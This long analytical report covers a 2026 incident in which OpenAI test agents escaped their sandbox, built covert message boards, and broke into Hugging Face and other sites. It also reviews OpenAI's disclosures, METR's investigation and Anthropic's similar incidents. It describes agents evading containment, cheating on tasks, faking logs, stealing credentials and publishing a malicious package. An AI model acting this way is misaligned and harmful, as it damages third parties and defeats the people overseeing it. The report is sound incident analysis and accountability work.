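The trouble began in training on May 8, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive but had no internet access. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. After reasoning for a long time, the agent tried to reach the internet through the package server. The attempt failed and left a file behind.

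On May 12 another agent needed a missing file and left a note on the server asking for it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own. The server became a message board where agents exchanged information about tasks they were supposed to do alone. The shared login let them do this without exploiting any flaw. OpenAI does not mention anyone noticing these first events at the time, and it probably reconstructed them later from its records.

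By May 26, partly using information from the message board, agents had found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the package server. Around that date, an internal team saw an agent using the board and also saw instances of disallowed internet access. OpenAI disclosed less about this warning than about any other, though it is the most important in the record. The company did not identify the team or explain how the team interpreted what it saw, whom the team told, or whether anyone considered stopping the training. OpenAI recorded no decision in May, only one from a month later, although *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) summarized the report as saying that OpenAI saw the escapes in late May and let the evaluation run.

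Also on May 26, agents in a different project, which did have internet access, found six exposed Hugging Face logins and used them to create pages on the site. One agent set up a relay there for sending requests to other websites. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July break-in. The May activity still looks like a precursor, since agents that could not get a file they needed used other people's credentials on the same company's platform. OpenAI did not say whether anyone noticed at the time or told Hugging Face.

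Agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the package server on June 26 and created accounts that would let them keep it. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted staff to scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the server to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. They apparently missed the previous day's takeover, and the agents kept control of the server for another week.

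The advice is easier to defend without hindsight. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so a responder could reasonably expect a run to set off security alarms. Willison wrote that he could see how a company might miss a tiny subset of its agents leaving each other messages in filenames. But the responders had found these messages between agents that were supposed to work alone, and had also found agents moving through a network that was not part of any task. Another team had seen similar behaviour a month earlier. OpenAI did not say whether the on-call staff knew that, but if they did, they were looking at a pattern rather than one odd run.

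Heavy use by the agents knocked out the package server late on July 4. On July 5, responders found unauthorized accounts and other changes that amounted to an administrator-level compromise. They took the server offline, preserved its storage, and revoked the agents' credentials. Over the next day, they rebuilt the server without the shared login, blocked the route the agents had used to gain control, and reported the flaw to JFrog.

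OpenAI wrote that the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents, although on-call responders had identified the board eight days earlier. Information about the board therefore seems to have been lost within the company's incident response, as well as between the team that saw the board in May and the people who handled the outage. The Kemeny Commission criticized this same lack of "closure".

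Cybersecurity testing resumed on July 7. The leaders believed the problem was a compromised server, and rebuilding it was a sensible fix for that. But the research model had trained during the weeks when the message board and internet access were available, and the rebuild erased the board without changing what the model had learned. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on July 8 (still the afternoon of July 7 in California). OpenAI did not disclose who had approved the restart or what they had been told.

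### The break-in and its discovery

According to Redwood Research, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in ExploitGym experiments on July 8. That day, agents built a new message board on the rebuilt server. On July 9, they gained a foothold outside OpenAI, in a customer's application on the cloud service Modal. On July 10, one of them found 14 exposed Hugging Face logins and shared them.

Between July 11 and July 13, the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) cites Hugging Face's finding that most of the agents' 17,600 actions did not work.

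According to OpenAI's blog post, the agents did not need the data, since many had already cheated to get the flags they had been asked to find. They kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read online that the test also checks whether an agent found the answer in the intended way, and they thought their answers would fail that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the break-in did not help them. Surprisingly, the technical report published the same day gives a different motive, describing the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

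On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent system had attacked it. Willison noted that the company did not yet know which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19 about unusual use of credentials linked to the package server. The alert concerned a different attack, in which agents in newer test runs were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. Over the next few hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the company's monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert.

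On July 20 the investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own breach. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role on July 21.

OpenAI learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face a week after the break-in ended, mainly because other agents then attacked OpenAI. In its first public post, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was accurate for the events of July 19, but most readers would have taken it to mean that OpenAI had detected the break-in at Hugging Face.

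### How OpenAI assigned responsibility

The August report does not blame any named employee. It attributes the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that led agents away from their goals. All three contributed, but OpenAI's own choices led to each of them.

ExploitGym had warned that some of its 898 tasks might be impossible, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI had also trained the research model for persistence and let some agents reason for far longer than customers' agents can. It had trained models to cooperate, and it believes the unauthorized messages grew out of that training.

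The combination of events in July may have been unusual, but agents had behaved in similar ways before, and training had rewarded some of that behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the test, copied the original and scored well. OpenAI later searched its records and found that this kind of cheating, along with probing of the surrounding infrastructure, had become more common over the training runs that contributed to the research model.

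OpenAI also emphasized previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. The agents did find several, and no company could have patched them before they were discovered. However, the first message board required only the shared login, and one of the flaws that agents used against OpenAI's systems on July 19 was already public. The monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on these tests. OpenAI acknowledged these weaknesses, so it did not use the unknown flaws as a complete excuse.

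Calling the main model involved an "internal-only research model" reassures customers that they were not using it, but does not reduce OpenAI's responsibility, because the company built the model, trained it and gave it the test. OpenAI's own follow-up experiments provide the strongest evidence that the developer's setup mattered as well as the model. In those experiments, running ExploitGym with the system prompt and surrounding software of OpenAI's public products could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

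The report protects senior staff more than junior staff. It describes the on-call responders as giving advice that turned out badly, and their leaders only as failing to see something. OpenAI did not say who received the advice on June 27, who should have told the leaders about the message board, or whether the leaders asked what the agents had been doing on the server. It also did not say what instructions the on-call staff had, how many alerts they were handling, or whether they could stop a run on their own authority. The Kemeny Commission asked similar questions about the crew at Three Mile Island.

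OpenAI also accepts more blame in its blog post than in its technical report. The report says only that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In the blog post, OpenAI says they "should have", and admits that weaknesses in how it responded to early signs and escalated them contributed to the incident.

OpenAI mostly avoided blaming operators. It examined its training, sandbox and monitoring in detail rather than stopping at the model or the on-call staff. Its account gives the least detail about human decisions, where blame would be most uncomfortable for the company.

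### Causes and remedies

OpenAI matched most of the causes it named with a remedy, though many of the remedies were unfinished when it published them.

| Cause | Main remedy | Status in late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cheated or persisted when tasks were impossible | Reward agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely | Expanding |
| Agents adopted goals from one another | Train models to distrust unauthorized instructions | In development |
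| The package server gave agents a way out | Isolate risky work more strictly and remove indirect routes to the internet | Partly in place |
| Monitors of models' reasoning did not cover the tests | Monitor all training and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Required |
| Staff did not escalate early warnings well | Set rules for when to escalate, who must respond, and who can stop or restart a run | Pause rule in place, other rules in development |

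The pause rule may be the most valuable change. The monitoring system is supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, responders then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and must pause the activity if they can't. They must therefore stop the activity when they are unsure, whereas in June a run continued unless someone saw a reason to stop it.

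If the rule had applied to the July 19 alert, staff would have paused the runs by about 13:03 UTC. The agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43, so a pause would probably have prevented them from doing so.

It is less clear that the rule would have helped on June 27. The on-call staff did not think that alert was false; they knew agents were scanning the network and considered it acceptable. Under the new rule, a responder could still dismiss an alert as normal behaviour for a hacking test. Much depends on which behaviours OpenAI classifies as severe. Its draft list includes attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorized coordination between agents, and the responders could see both that day. If OpenAI keeps those items and treats them as grounds for pausing, the new system would have stopped the June run.

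OpenAI also plans to clarify "decision rights", meaning who may pause or end a run, isolate a system, notify outside parties and approve a restart. This addresses a gap, since the company's account of July 7 does not identify anyone who decided that testing was safe to resume. But the report's "Changes made" section describes most of this as work that OpenAI "will" do or "is developing".

According to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had adjusted its monitors to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident, so an incident they had not been adjusted to catch would be a fairer test. Better detection also helps only if people act on the alerts, and testing continued or soon resumed after staff received alerts on June 27 and July 5.

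OpenAI presented the August report as an account of technical lessons and said it was separately reviewing how it responds to misbehaviour during training and testing. That review should cover the questions the report leaves open about who knew what, and when. OpenAI said the work was continuing and would lead to further improvements, but it did not promise to publish the results, and it is unclear whether it has published them. Like the August report, FENOC's slides after Davis-Besse were incomplete, leaving out what the company had told its regulator.

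### What each disclosure added

The first post, on July 21, mentioned no earlier incident. It described the test environment as "highly isolated", although responders had found its package server compromised 16 days earlier. Some omissions were understandable, because OpenAI called its findings preliminary and had connected its agents to the breach only the day before.

Three days after the first post, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported on the calls for disclosure. Hugging Face's CEO wanted OpenAI to release the details of the hack so that others in the industry could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

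Hugging Face then published its own 23-page timeline, which Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, praised as extremely detailed. On July 28, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its first post, disclosing that the agents had left the sandbox through Artifactory and had used four accounts on four other services. The additions still did not mention that agents had taken over the package server in June. OpenAI had known about that compromise for more than three weeks by then, but it may have left it out because it wanted to finish the investigation first.

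The update also changed OpenAI's description of the main model involved, from a "pre-release model" on July 21 to an "internal-only research prototype" that was never intended for release. OpenAI added that no models planned for "upcoming release" had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. This wording did not rule out GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already been released, but Forlini understood it to mean that none of the models that exploited Hugging Face were intended for public release. The August report shows that one GPT-5.6 agent had run code on a Hugging Face server and another had copied private data into a public dataset.

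At the Black Hat security conference on August 5, OpenAI staff described the message board and traced it back to May. The late-May sighting and the June 27 advice seem to have become public only with the August 26 report, so the public learned what the staff had known after it learned what the models had done. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* treated the sighting and the advice as its main news.

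Journalists also found gaps in the August report. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had left out the prompt it gave the agents, any code, and the actual messages they exchanged. The missing prompt matters because OpenAI's experiments suggest that prompts and surrounding software have a large effect on this behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the report contained essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models and none from employees. The accompanying blog post partly fills these gaps by quoting the agents' reasoning and messages. In one case, an agent recognized that it should not harm real systems, then went ahead after another agent gave it permission. Neither document quotes an employee's reasoning from the time.

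In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) were more alarmed by the limits of the investigation than by the incident. The outside researchers could not supply the missing information about staff decisions because their scope excluded the earlier incidents and OpenAI's own investigation (METR, 2026).

*An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment* quotes a July Reuters report in which people familiar with the matter said an agent had left notes explaining how agents could free themselves from OpenAI's constraints. One of these people added that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. The notes may well be the message board that OpenAI later described, but the August report does not mention any disconnected monitoring, so that claim remains unresolved.

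### Incidents outside the report

In early September OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had also used a German programming wiki as a message board. Independent researchers had found more than 15,000 edits there in late August, and Reuters reported their discovery. OpenAI officials had learned of the activity weeks earlier but kept it quiet while they dealt with the fallout from the Hugging Face intrusion, according to the Reuters report quoted in *AI Agents Hijacked German Wiki to Cheat, OpenAI Delayed Disclosure* (Paganini, 2026).

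An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that incident. The report's own scope weakens that defence. It covers the July 19 attack on OpenAI's own systems and the May activity on Hugging Face, though it describes both as separate from the break-in. It also calls the circumstances rare and says that agents learned to use improvised channels only "in rare cases" during training. A second message board, on a stranger's website, was directly relevant to those claims. Reuters later reported that agents had used at least ten more sites in this way, including a chemistry wiki set up by a Massachusetts teacher, and that OpenAI had not publicly explained how or why.

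More cases emerged as OpenAI continued to search its records. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that on June 18 an OpenAI agent had got into a public portal for health statistics. The government said that no personal information had been accessed, but Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to disclose the incident, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). The incident happened after the late-May sighting and before the June 27 alert. If OpenAI had investigated its agents' internet access in May, it might have prevented both this incident and the later one.

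*OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties by late September. The company also published anonymized summaries of what its agents had done. On the web page that collects its findings, it conceded that it had first understood the Hugging Face incident "primarily as a security issue". That initial view may help explain the failures of June and July. A security team that finds a compromised server will look for the flaw and close it, but it has less reason to ask why the agents tried to get out or whether they would try again.

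OpenAI deserves some credit for the growing number of cases, because it found many of them in its own search. Other developers also looked again, including Anthropic, which soon reported break-ins by its own models. But at least two of OpenAI's decisions can fairly be called selective reporting. It did not mention the June takeover of the package server in its July posts, and it disclosed the German wiki only after outsiders had found it.

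### Whether haste played a part

OpenAI gave no reason for letting the run continue on June 27 or for resuming tests on July 7. Stopping would have slowed research, and in its first post the company described its new controls as coming "at the cost of research velocity". One of the models under test, GPT-5.6 Sol, came out in July, and OpenAI uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. Delaying the tests could therefore have delayed a product. But no public evidence connects either decision to a launch date, and the main model in the incident was never going to be a product. Staff may have thought in June that the problem was minor and in July that it was fixed.

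Afterwards, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*) and delayed its next model, Astra. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. In an interview quoted by Mowshowitz, Sam Altman said it was "a good time to slow down". OpenAI's willingness to accept these delays suggests that it took the danger seriously once it was public, but is little evidence of how it weighed speed against caution in June, when it faced no outside scrutiny.

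Investigators may be able to find out why OpenAI staff acted as they did. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in the week of the August report, and other states asked the company to preserve internal documents, according to Axios. Staff messages about the June 27 alert and the July 7 restart would be better evidence of their reasons than anything OpenAI has published.

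## The outside investigation of OpenAI and the dismissal of three researchers

OpenAI let outsiders examine part of the Hugging Face break-in while its own inquiry was still under way. It reached an agreement with METR, a nonprofit evaluator, on July 29, 2026, and work began at OpenAI's offices that evening. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) described their findings and the terms they worked under in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's report. Wijk and Cotra are METR staff, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was on contract to METR.

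OpenAI had a large say in which questions the outside investigator examined, which files the investigator received and what could be cut from the result. Even a careful and honest investigator can leave a one-sided record if the company under investigation has that much influence.

### Seven questions about the agents

The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the nature of the test contributed. The first six closely matched questions METR had proposed in a post the day before, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

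None of the questions concerned OpenAI's staff. The agreement did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned remedies, or the extent of the security breach. It also left out questions from METR's post about whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, June 26 to July 13. It said a model first gained administrator access to the package server on June 26, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13. The transcripts and Hugging Face's account support the end date, but confirming the start date was outside the investigation's scope. The period excluded the message boards of May, the late-May sighting by an internal team, and the July 19 attack on OpenAI's own systems.

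The choice of questions limited the investigation more than the choice of dates did. The period it covered included the on-call staff's advice of June 27 and the restart of testing on July 7, but the investigators had no mandate to ask who made those decisions or why.

Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out, and checking its claims was not part of their job. Their independent report, published the same day, provides a partial check on OpenAI's account of the agents' behaviour but none on its account of staff decisions. Readers could easily have taken it as confirmation of both.

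### What the investigators could see

The original plan was for two days on site. For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out in drafts of their report that this selection was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back twice, on August 5–6 and August 15–16. For the final visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. Some were also in the first set, so the investigators had roughly 1,300 transcripts in total. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

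They tested whether the transcripts were complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board, although many transcripts were missing small parts. This check was much better than relying on OpenAI's word, but OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

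Wijk and colleagues could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems. They spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers, whom they found forthcoming. The investigators could not run the research model behind about 95 percent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution after a break-in, but it prevented the most direct test of what else the model might do.

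Another weakness was that the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code under a harmless description, and the summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive.

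The investigators noticed no specific lies by GPT-5.6 Sol, but they were not confident they would have caught one. They also found that agents in about 7 percent of the transcripts had faked some of the recorded actions. These fakes were small and obvious tests, and subtler ones would have been harder to find, particularly in six days.

### What they could publish

OpenAI had agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The investigators could then state at the top of their report whether important material was missing. In the published report, they state that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

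One of the noted redactions covers how OpenAI had trained and used the research model. This is a significant gap because those training choices are central to judging how much responsibility OpenAI bears. The company also allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

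OpenAI had legitimate reasons to protect technical secrets. METR disclosed on August 31 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information. But a right to redact anything non-public also lets a company remove facts that are merely embarrassing, and readers have to trust the investigators to object if it does.

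METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work, but it accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models, worth an estimated $400,000. The credits are unlikely to have swayed an organization that had raised about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. METR depends on developers much more for access than for money, because only OpenAI could have supplied the transcripts.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledged this pressure in a footnote. They wrote that they had been "consciously aware" that their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. They said this awareness affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive claims.

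The admission makes the report more trustworthy, since few investigators volunteer one, but readers still can't tell which passages would have been harsher. The softening probably affected emphasis and tone more than facts, but emphasis influences how serious an incident appears.

### Objections to the terms

Critics accepted that the investigators had done good work but objected to the conditions they worked under. Some argued that the team was too small and the questions too narrow, especially because agents had taken control of OpenAI's own systems outside the dates chosen for the investigation. Others thought it was misleading to call the investigation "independent" when OpenAI could redact the report and decide whether to invite the investigators back. In their view, OpenAI got public credit for an outside investigation without the scrutiny that should come with one.

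Defenders replied that OpenAI had twice widened access after the investigators identified gaps. Wijk and colleagues confirmed that the extra data substantially improved their understanding and led them to revise the report. The wider access is good evidence that OpenAI wanted them to understand the agents' behaviour. It does not address the complaint about scope, because the later visits added time and transcripts but no questions about the company's conduct.

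Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, wanted a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and work with outside specialists such as METR. They wrote that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". That is a fair description of access to OpenAI's records, at least before any state investigation produces results, but it overlooks Hugging Face, which investigated the intrusion on its own servers. The Kemeny Commission, by contrast, did not need the utility's permission to ask about its managers.

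### METR's proposal and the Senate hearing

In July, METR had called for fuller investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted developers to log incidents systematically and examine the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading these investigations or at least reviewing them thoroughly.

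The first part of an investigation would establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether they deceived people or colluded. In the second, investigators would look for the cause by trying to trace the behaviour to particular training runs, and would judge whether the developer's planned remedies addressed what they found.

This requires much more access than OpenAI gave. Researchers would run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would interview staff and use classifiers to search the training data for earlier incidents. Ideally, they could also see how a model behaves when its developer trains it without part of the data. If the misbehaviour disappears, that part probably contributed to it.

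METR acknowledged that such work could take weeks or months, and that a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner. The August report fits the description of that narrower investigation. A developer has less reason to agree to the longer one once news coverage has faded, so whether it takes place should not depend on the developer's willingness at that point.

Even the full proposal is mainly about models and their training. It would probably show whether OpenAI had rewarded agents for getting around obstacles, but it would be less likely to show why a warning failed to reach the right manager, unless investigators also asked about staff decisions in their interviews and could compare the answers with internal messages.

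On September 30, METR president Chris Painter told a Senate homeland security subcommittee that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information" about what people had actually observed AI systems do. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) addressed the Hugging Face break-in, patterns across the industry, and ways to anticipate future incidents.

Painter could speak about the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI was better placed to answer a question about its own decisions. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, said that Sam Altman had declined an invitation, according to Liu (2026) in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. Hawley suggested that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause.

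The day before the hearing, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the intrusion broke the state's computer-access law. The group wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". If the case goes far enough, the court could require OpenAI to produce internal documents that METR had no power to demand.

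### Broader terms at Anthropic

In September, Anthropic announced an agreement for METR to investigate four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests. The agreement runs for eight weeks and gives METR broad access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic employees may share confidential information with the investigators.

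METR therefore has far more time to examine less evidence. The four incidents involved seven test runs with one agent each, whereas about 1,200 agents had used OpenAI's message board. METR can also search other transcripts for a wider pattern, which the OpenAI agreement had excluded. Anthropic benefited before the investigation produced any findings, because it discovered one of the four incidents after assembling transcripts for METR.

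Anthropic keeps some control because any extension requires its agreement, though it said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary. METR's list of posts up to September 30 includes no results from the investigation, but it was too early to expect any. The value of the terms will depend on what METR can publish and whether it asks about Anthropic's staff as well as its models.

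### The dismissals

Around October 1, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Jasmine Wang was a program manager. OpenAI said in its first statement that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

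In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter they made public on October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. The company responded the next day that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but did not describe any of them publicly.

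The three researchers' accounts differ from one another as well as from the company's:

- **Korbak** said OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. He replied publicly that talking to METR was his job.
- **Wang** said the reason she received was that she had accessed an executive's email. The executive had given her access for recruiting, and the IT department had not removed it when she asked. She later opened a sensitive message by accident, and she said she reported this to the executive within minutes.
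- **Balesni** was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said he had removed sensitive details before sharing documents, checked with his managers, and understood that senior leaders supported the work.

In their letter they also denied leaking information for an article in The Information about a new type of model that would be harder to monitor. They mentioned rumours about a shared board-level memo and said OpenAI had never raised the matter with them.

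### What remains in dispute

Very little is certain about METR's part in the dismissals. Korbak handled technical contact with METR for OpenAI, and he says the company objected to how he did so. Forlini reported that OpenAI had not linked the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. Wang's account of her dismissal does not involve METR, and Balesni's outside work was on a different project. The three dismissals may therefore have had separate causes, even though OpenAI announced them together.

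OpenAI's denial and Korbak's account of the meeting could both be true. A company could dismiss an employee for sharing more than its rules allowed and truthfully say that his views on safety were not the reason. It could also use such a rule as a pretext. OpenAI had been able to redact METR's published report, so if it did object to Korbak's conduct, it was probably objecting to something he had said or sent in private.

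The main disagreement is over whether OpenAI's rules were clear. OpenAI says they were, but the researchers wrote that for the Hugging Face investigation "internal policies were being developed in real time". The written policies from July and August, together with any approvals from managers, would largely settle this. OpenAI's case is weak if it wrote the relevant rule only after Korbak's conversations with METR, but if he knew about the rule and ignored it, his defence that the contact was part of his job is much less persuasive.

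Wang's account raises the question of whether OpenAI blamed her for an access-control failure because she was the person nearest to it. She says she had already asked others to fix it. OpenAI may have found something more serious than one accidental click, but outsiders cannot tell unless it describes the violation or publishes what happened to her request.

Balesni wrote that OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. No public evidence proves this, or that the company was punishing anyone for reporting a problem. The suspicion is understandable because two of them were involved in a sensitive investigation, but people who handle a lot of confidential material also have more opportunities to break the rules about it. OpenAI's account is equally unproved. The company has asked the public to accept a finding of misconduct without disclosing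 the specifics or the evidence, though it may have good reasons to keep personnel matters private.

### The effect on other employees

The dismissals could discourage openness even if OpenAI had good grounds for each one, because other employees do not know those grounds. They know only that two people who worked on the investigation have lost their jobs, and that one of them says he was dismissed because of how he talked to the investigators. Korbak and colleagues warned that if conduct considered normal a month earlier could now lead to sudden dismissal, everyone at OpenAI would be "left guessing where the line is".

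Blameless post-mortems are meant to keep people from staying silent for fear of punishment, and outside investigations are especially vulnerable to that silence. Wijk and colleagues relied on OpenAI's researchers to explain how the company had assembled the data, and several of them told the investigators that its models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. An employee afraid of punishment might have answered only the literal question, and the investigators would not have known what they had missed.

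So far, the evidence that people have become afraid to speak comes mainly from the three researchers, who said this about former colleagues. They have a personal stake in the dispute, but they also know the people concerned. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or narrowing METR's access. Later in October, METR was still able to report gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, which is some evidence that OpenAI had not ended the work.

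On September 12, before the dismissals, Altman publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have. The researchers asked OpenAI to keep that promise and set out how staff may work with outside safety organizations. Anthropic's agreement with METR is a model because it explicitly permits employees to share confidential information. OpenAI could adopt a similar rule, with whatever exceptions it needs, without reopening the three cases.

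## Anthropic's changing account of its 2026 incidents

OpenAI's first post about the Hugging Face break-in, on July 21, 2026, prompted Anthropic to search its own security tests for similar behaviour. Anthropic found that Claude models had also broken into real companies' systems. It explained these intrusions three times in six weeks, changing the explanation each time. In October it reported more incidents, including one in which a model had sent police a false tip about a murder. Companies rarely revise a post-mortem in public, so these posts offer an unusual chance to compare an explanation written within a week with one that staff had tested.

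### Three intrusions found in July

Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on July 30, 2026. The company had searched 141,006 test runs in which, it said, Claude could have reached the internet, and found three intrusions involving six runs. All three happened in tests built by Irregular, an outside company that evaluates models. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block hacking, because Anthropic wanted to measure what they could do.

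As in OpenAI's ExploitGym, the model had to find a hidden flag, here by breaking into a fictional organization's machines. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the model did have access because of what the company called a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. The prompt set no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

Claude Opus 4.7 caused the most damage. The fictional company in its exercise had nearly the same name as a real one, and in four separate runs the model attacked the real company after making no progress against the simulated target. It took login credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote that the company was real but continued the attack.

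Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, found a document telling the fictional company's developers to install a Python package that did not exist. The model built a malicious package with that name and went to great lengths to open an account on PyPI, the public registry where programmers download Python packages, so that it could publish the package there. PyPI removed it within about an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. One was a security company's scanner, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems.

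Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the system clocks showed the year as 2026, which was correct.

An internal research model carried out the remaining intrusion. When it couldn't reach its target, it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application using well-known techniques. It stopped after concluding that the company was real and unrelated to the exercise.

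### The first explanation

Anthropic blamed a "harness and operational failure" more than any misalignment in its models. (A harness is the software that runs a model through a test.) In Anthropic's view, Claude had been following instructions under a false belief. The prompt ruled out internet access, so the model assumed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems it encountered were part of the exercise. Anthropic said that many factors had contributed but that, in keeping with a blameless post-mortem culture, it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

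That promise had practical value because it meant Anthropic would not leave the repairs to Irregular, but it did not establish who had been responsible for the failure. Anthropic did not explain what each side had misunderstood, who had configured the network, or whose job it was to check. It admitted that both companies could have tested the connections beforehand, watched the logs during the runs, or read more transcripts afterwards. It also thought Claude would probably never have gone onto the internet if the prompt, which was Anthropic's responsibility, had stated which systems were in scope.

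In this version of Anthropic's account, the people who set up the test were closest to the failure, and the model was like an employee given bad instructions. Many readers mainly blamed the partner. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, described Anthropic as "blaming misconfigured third-party testing environments". Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) was more even-handed, reporting a misunderstanding between the two companies.

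Some of the evidence in the July post already did not fit this explanation well. A belief that everything was simulated cannot explain why Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company it had recognized as real. Anthropic disclosed this and also wrote that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell "short of ideal behavior", but it treated both as qualifications to an account centered on a misconfigured network.

### The UK institute's incident

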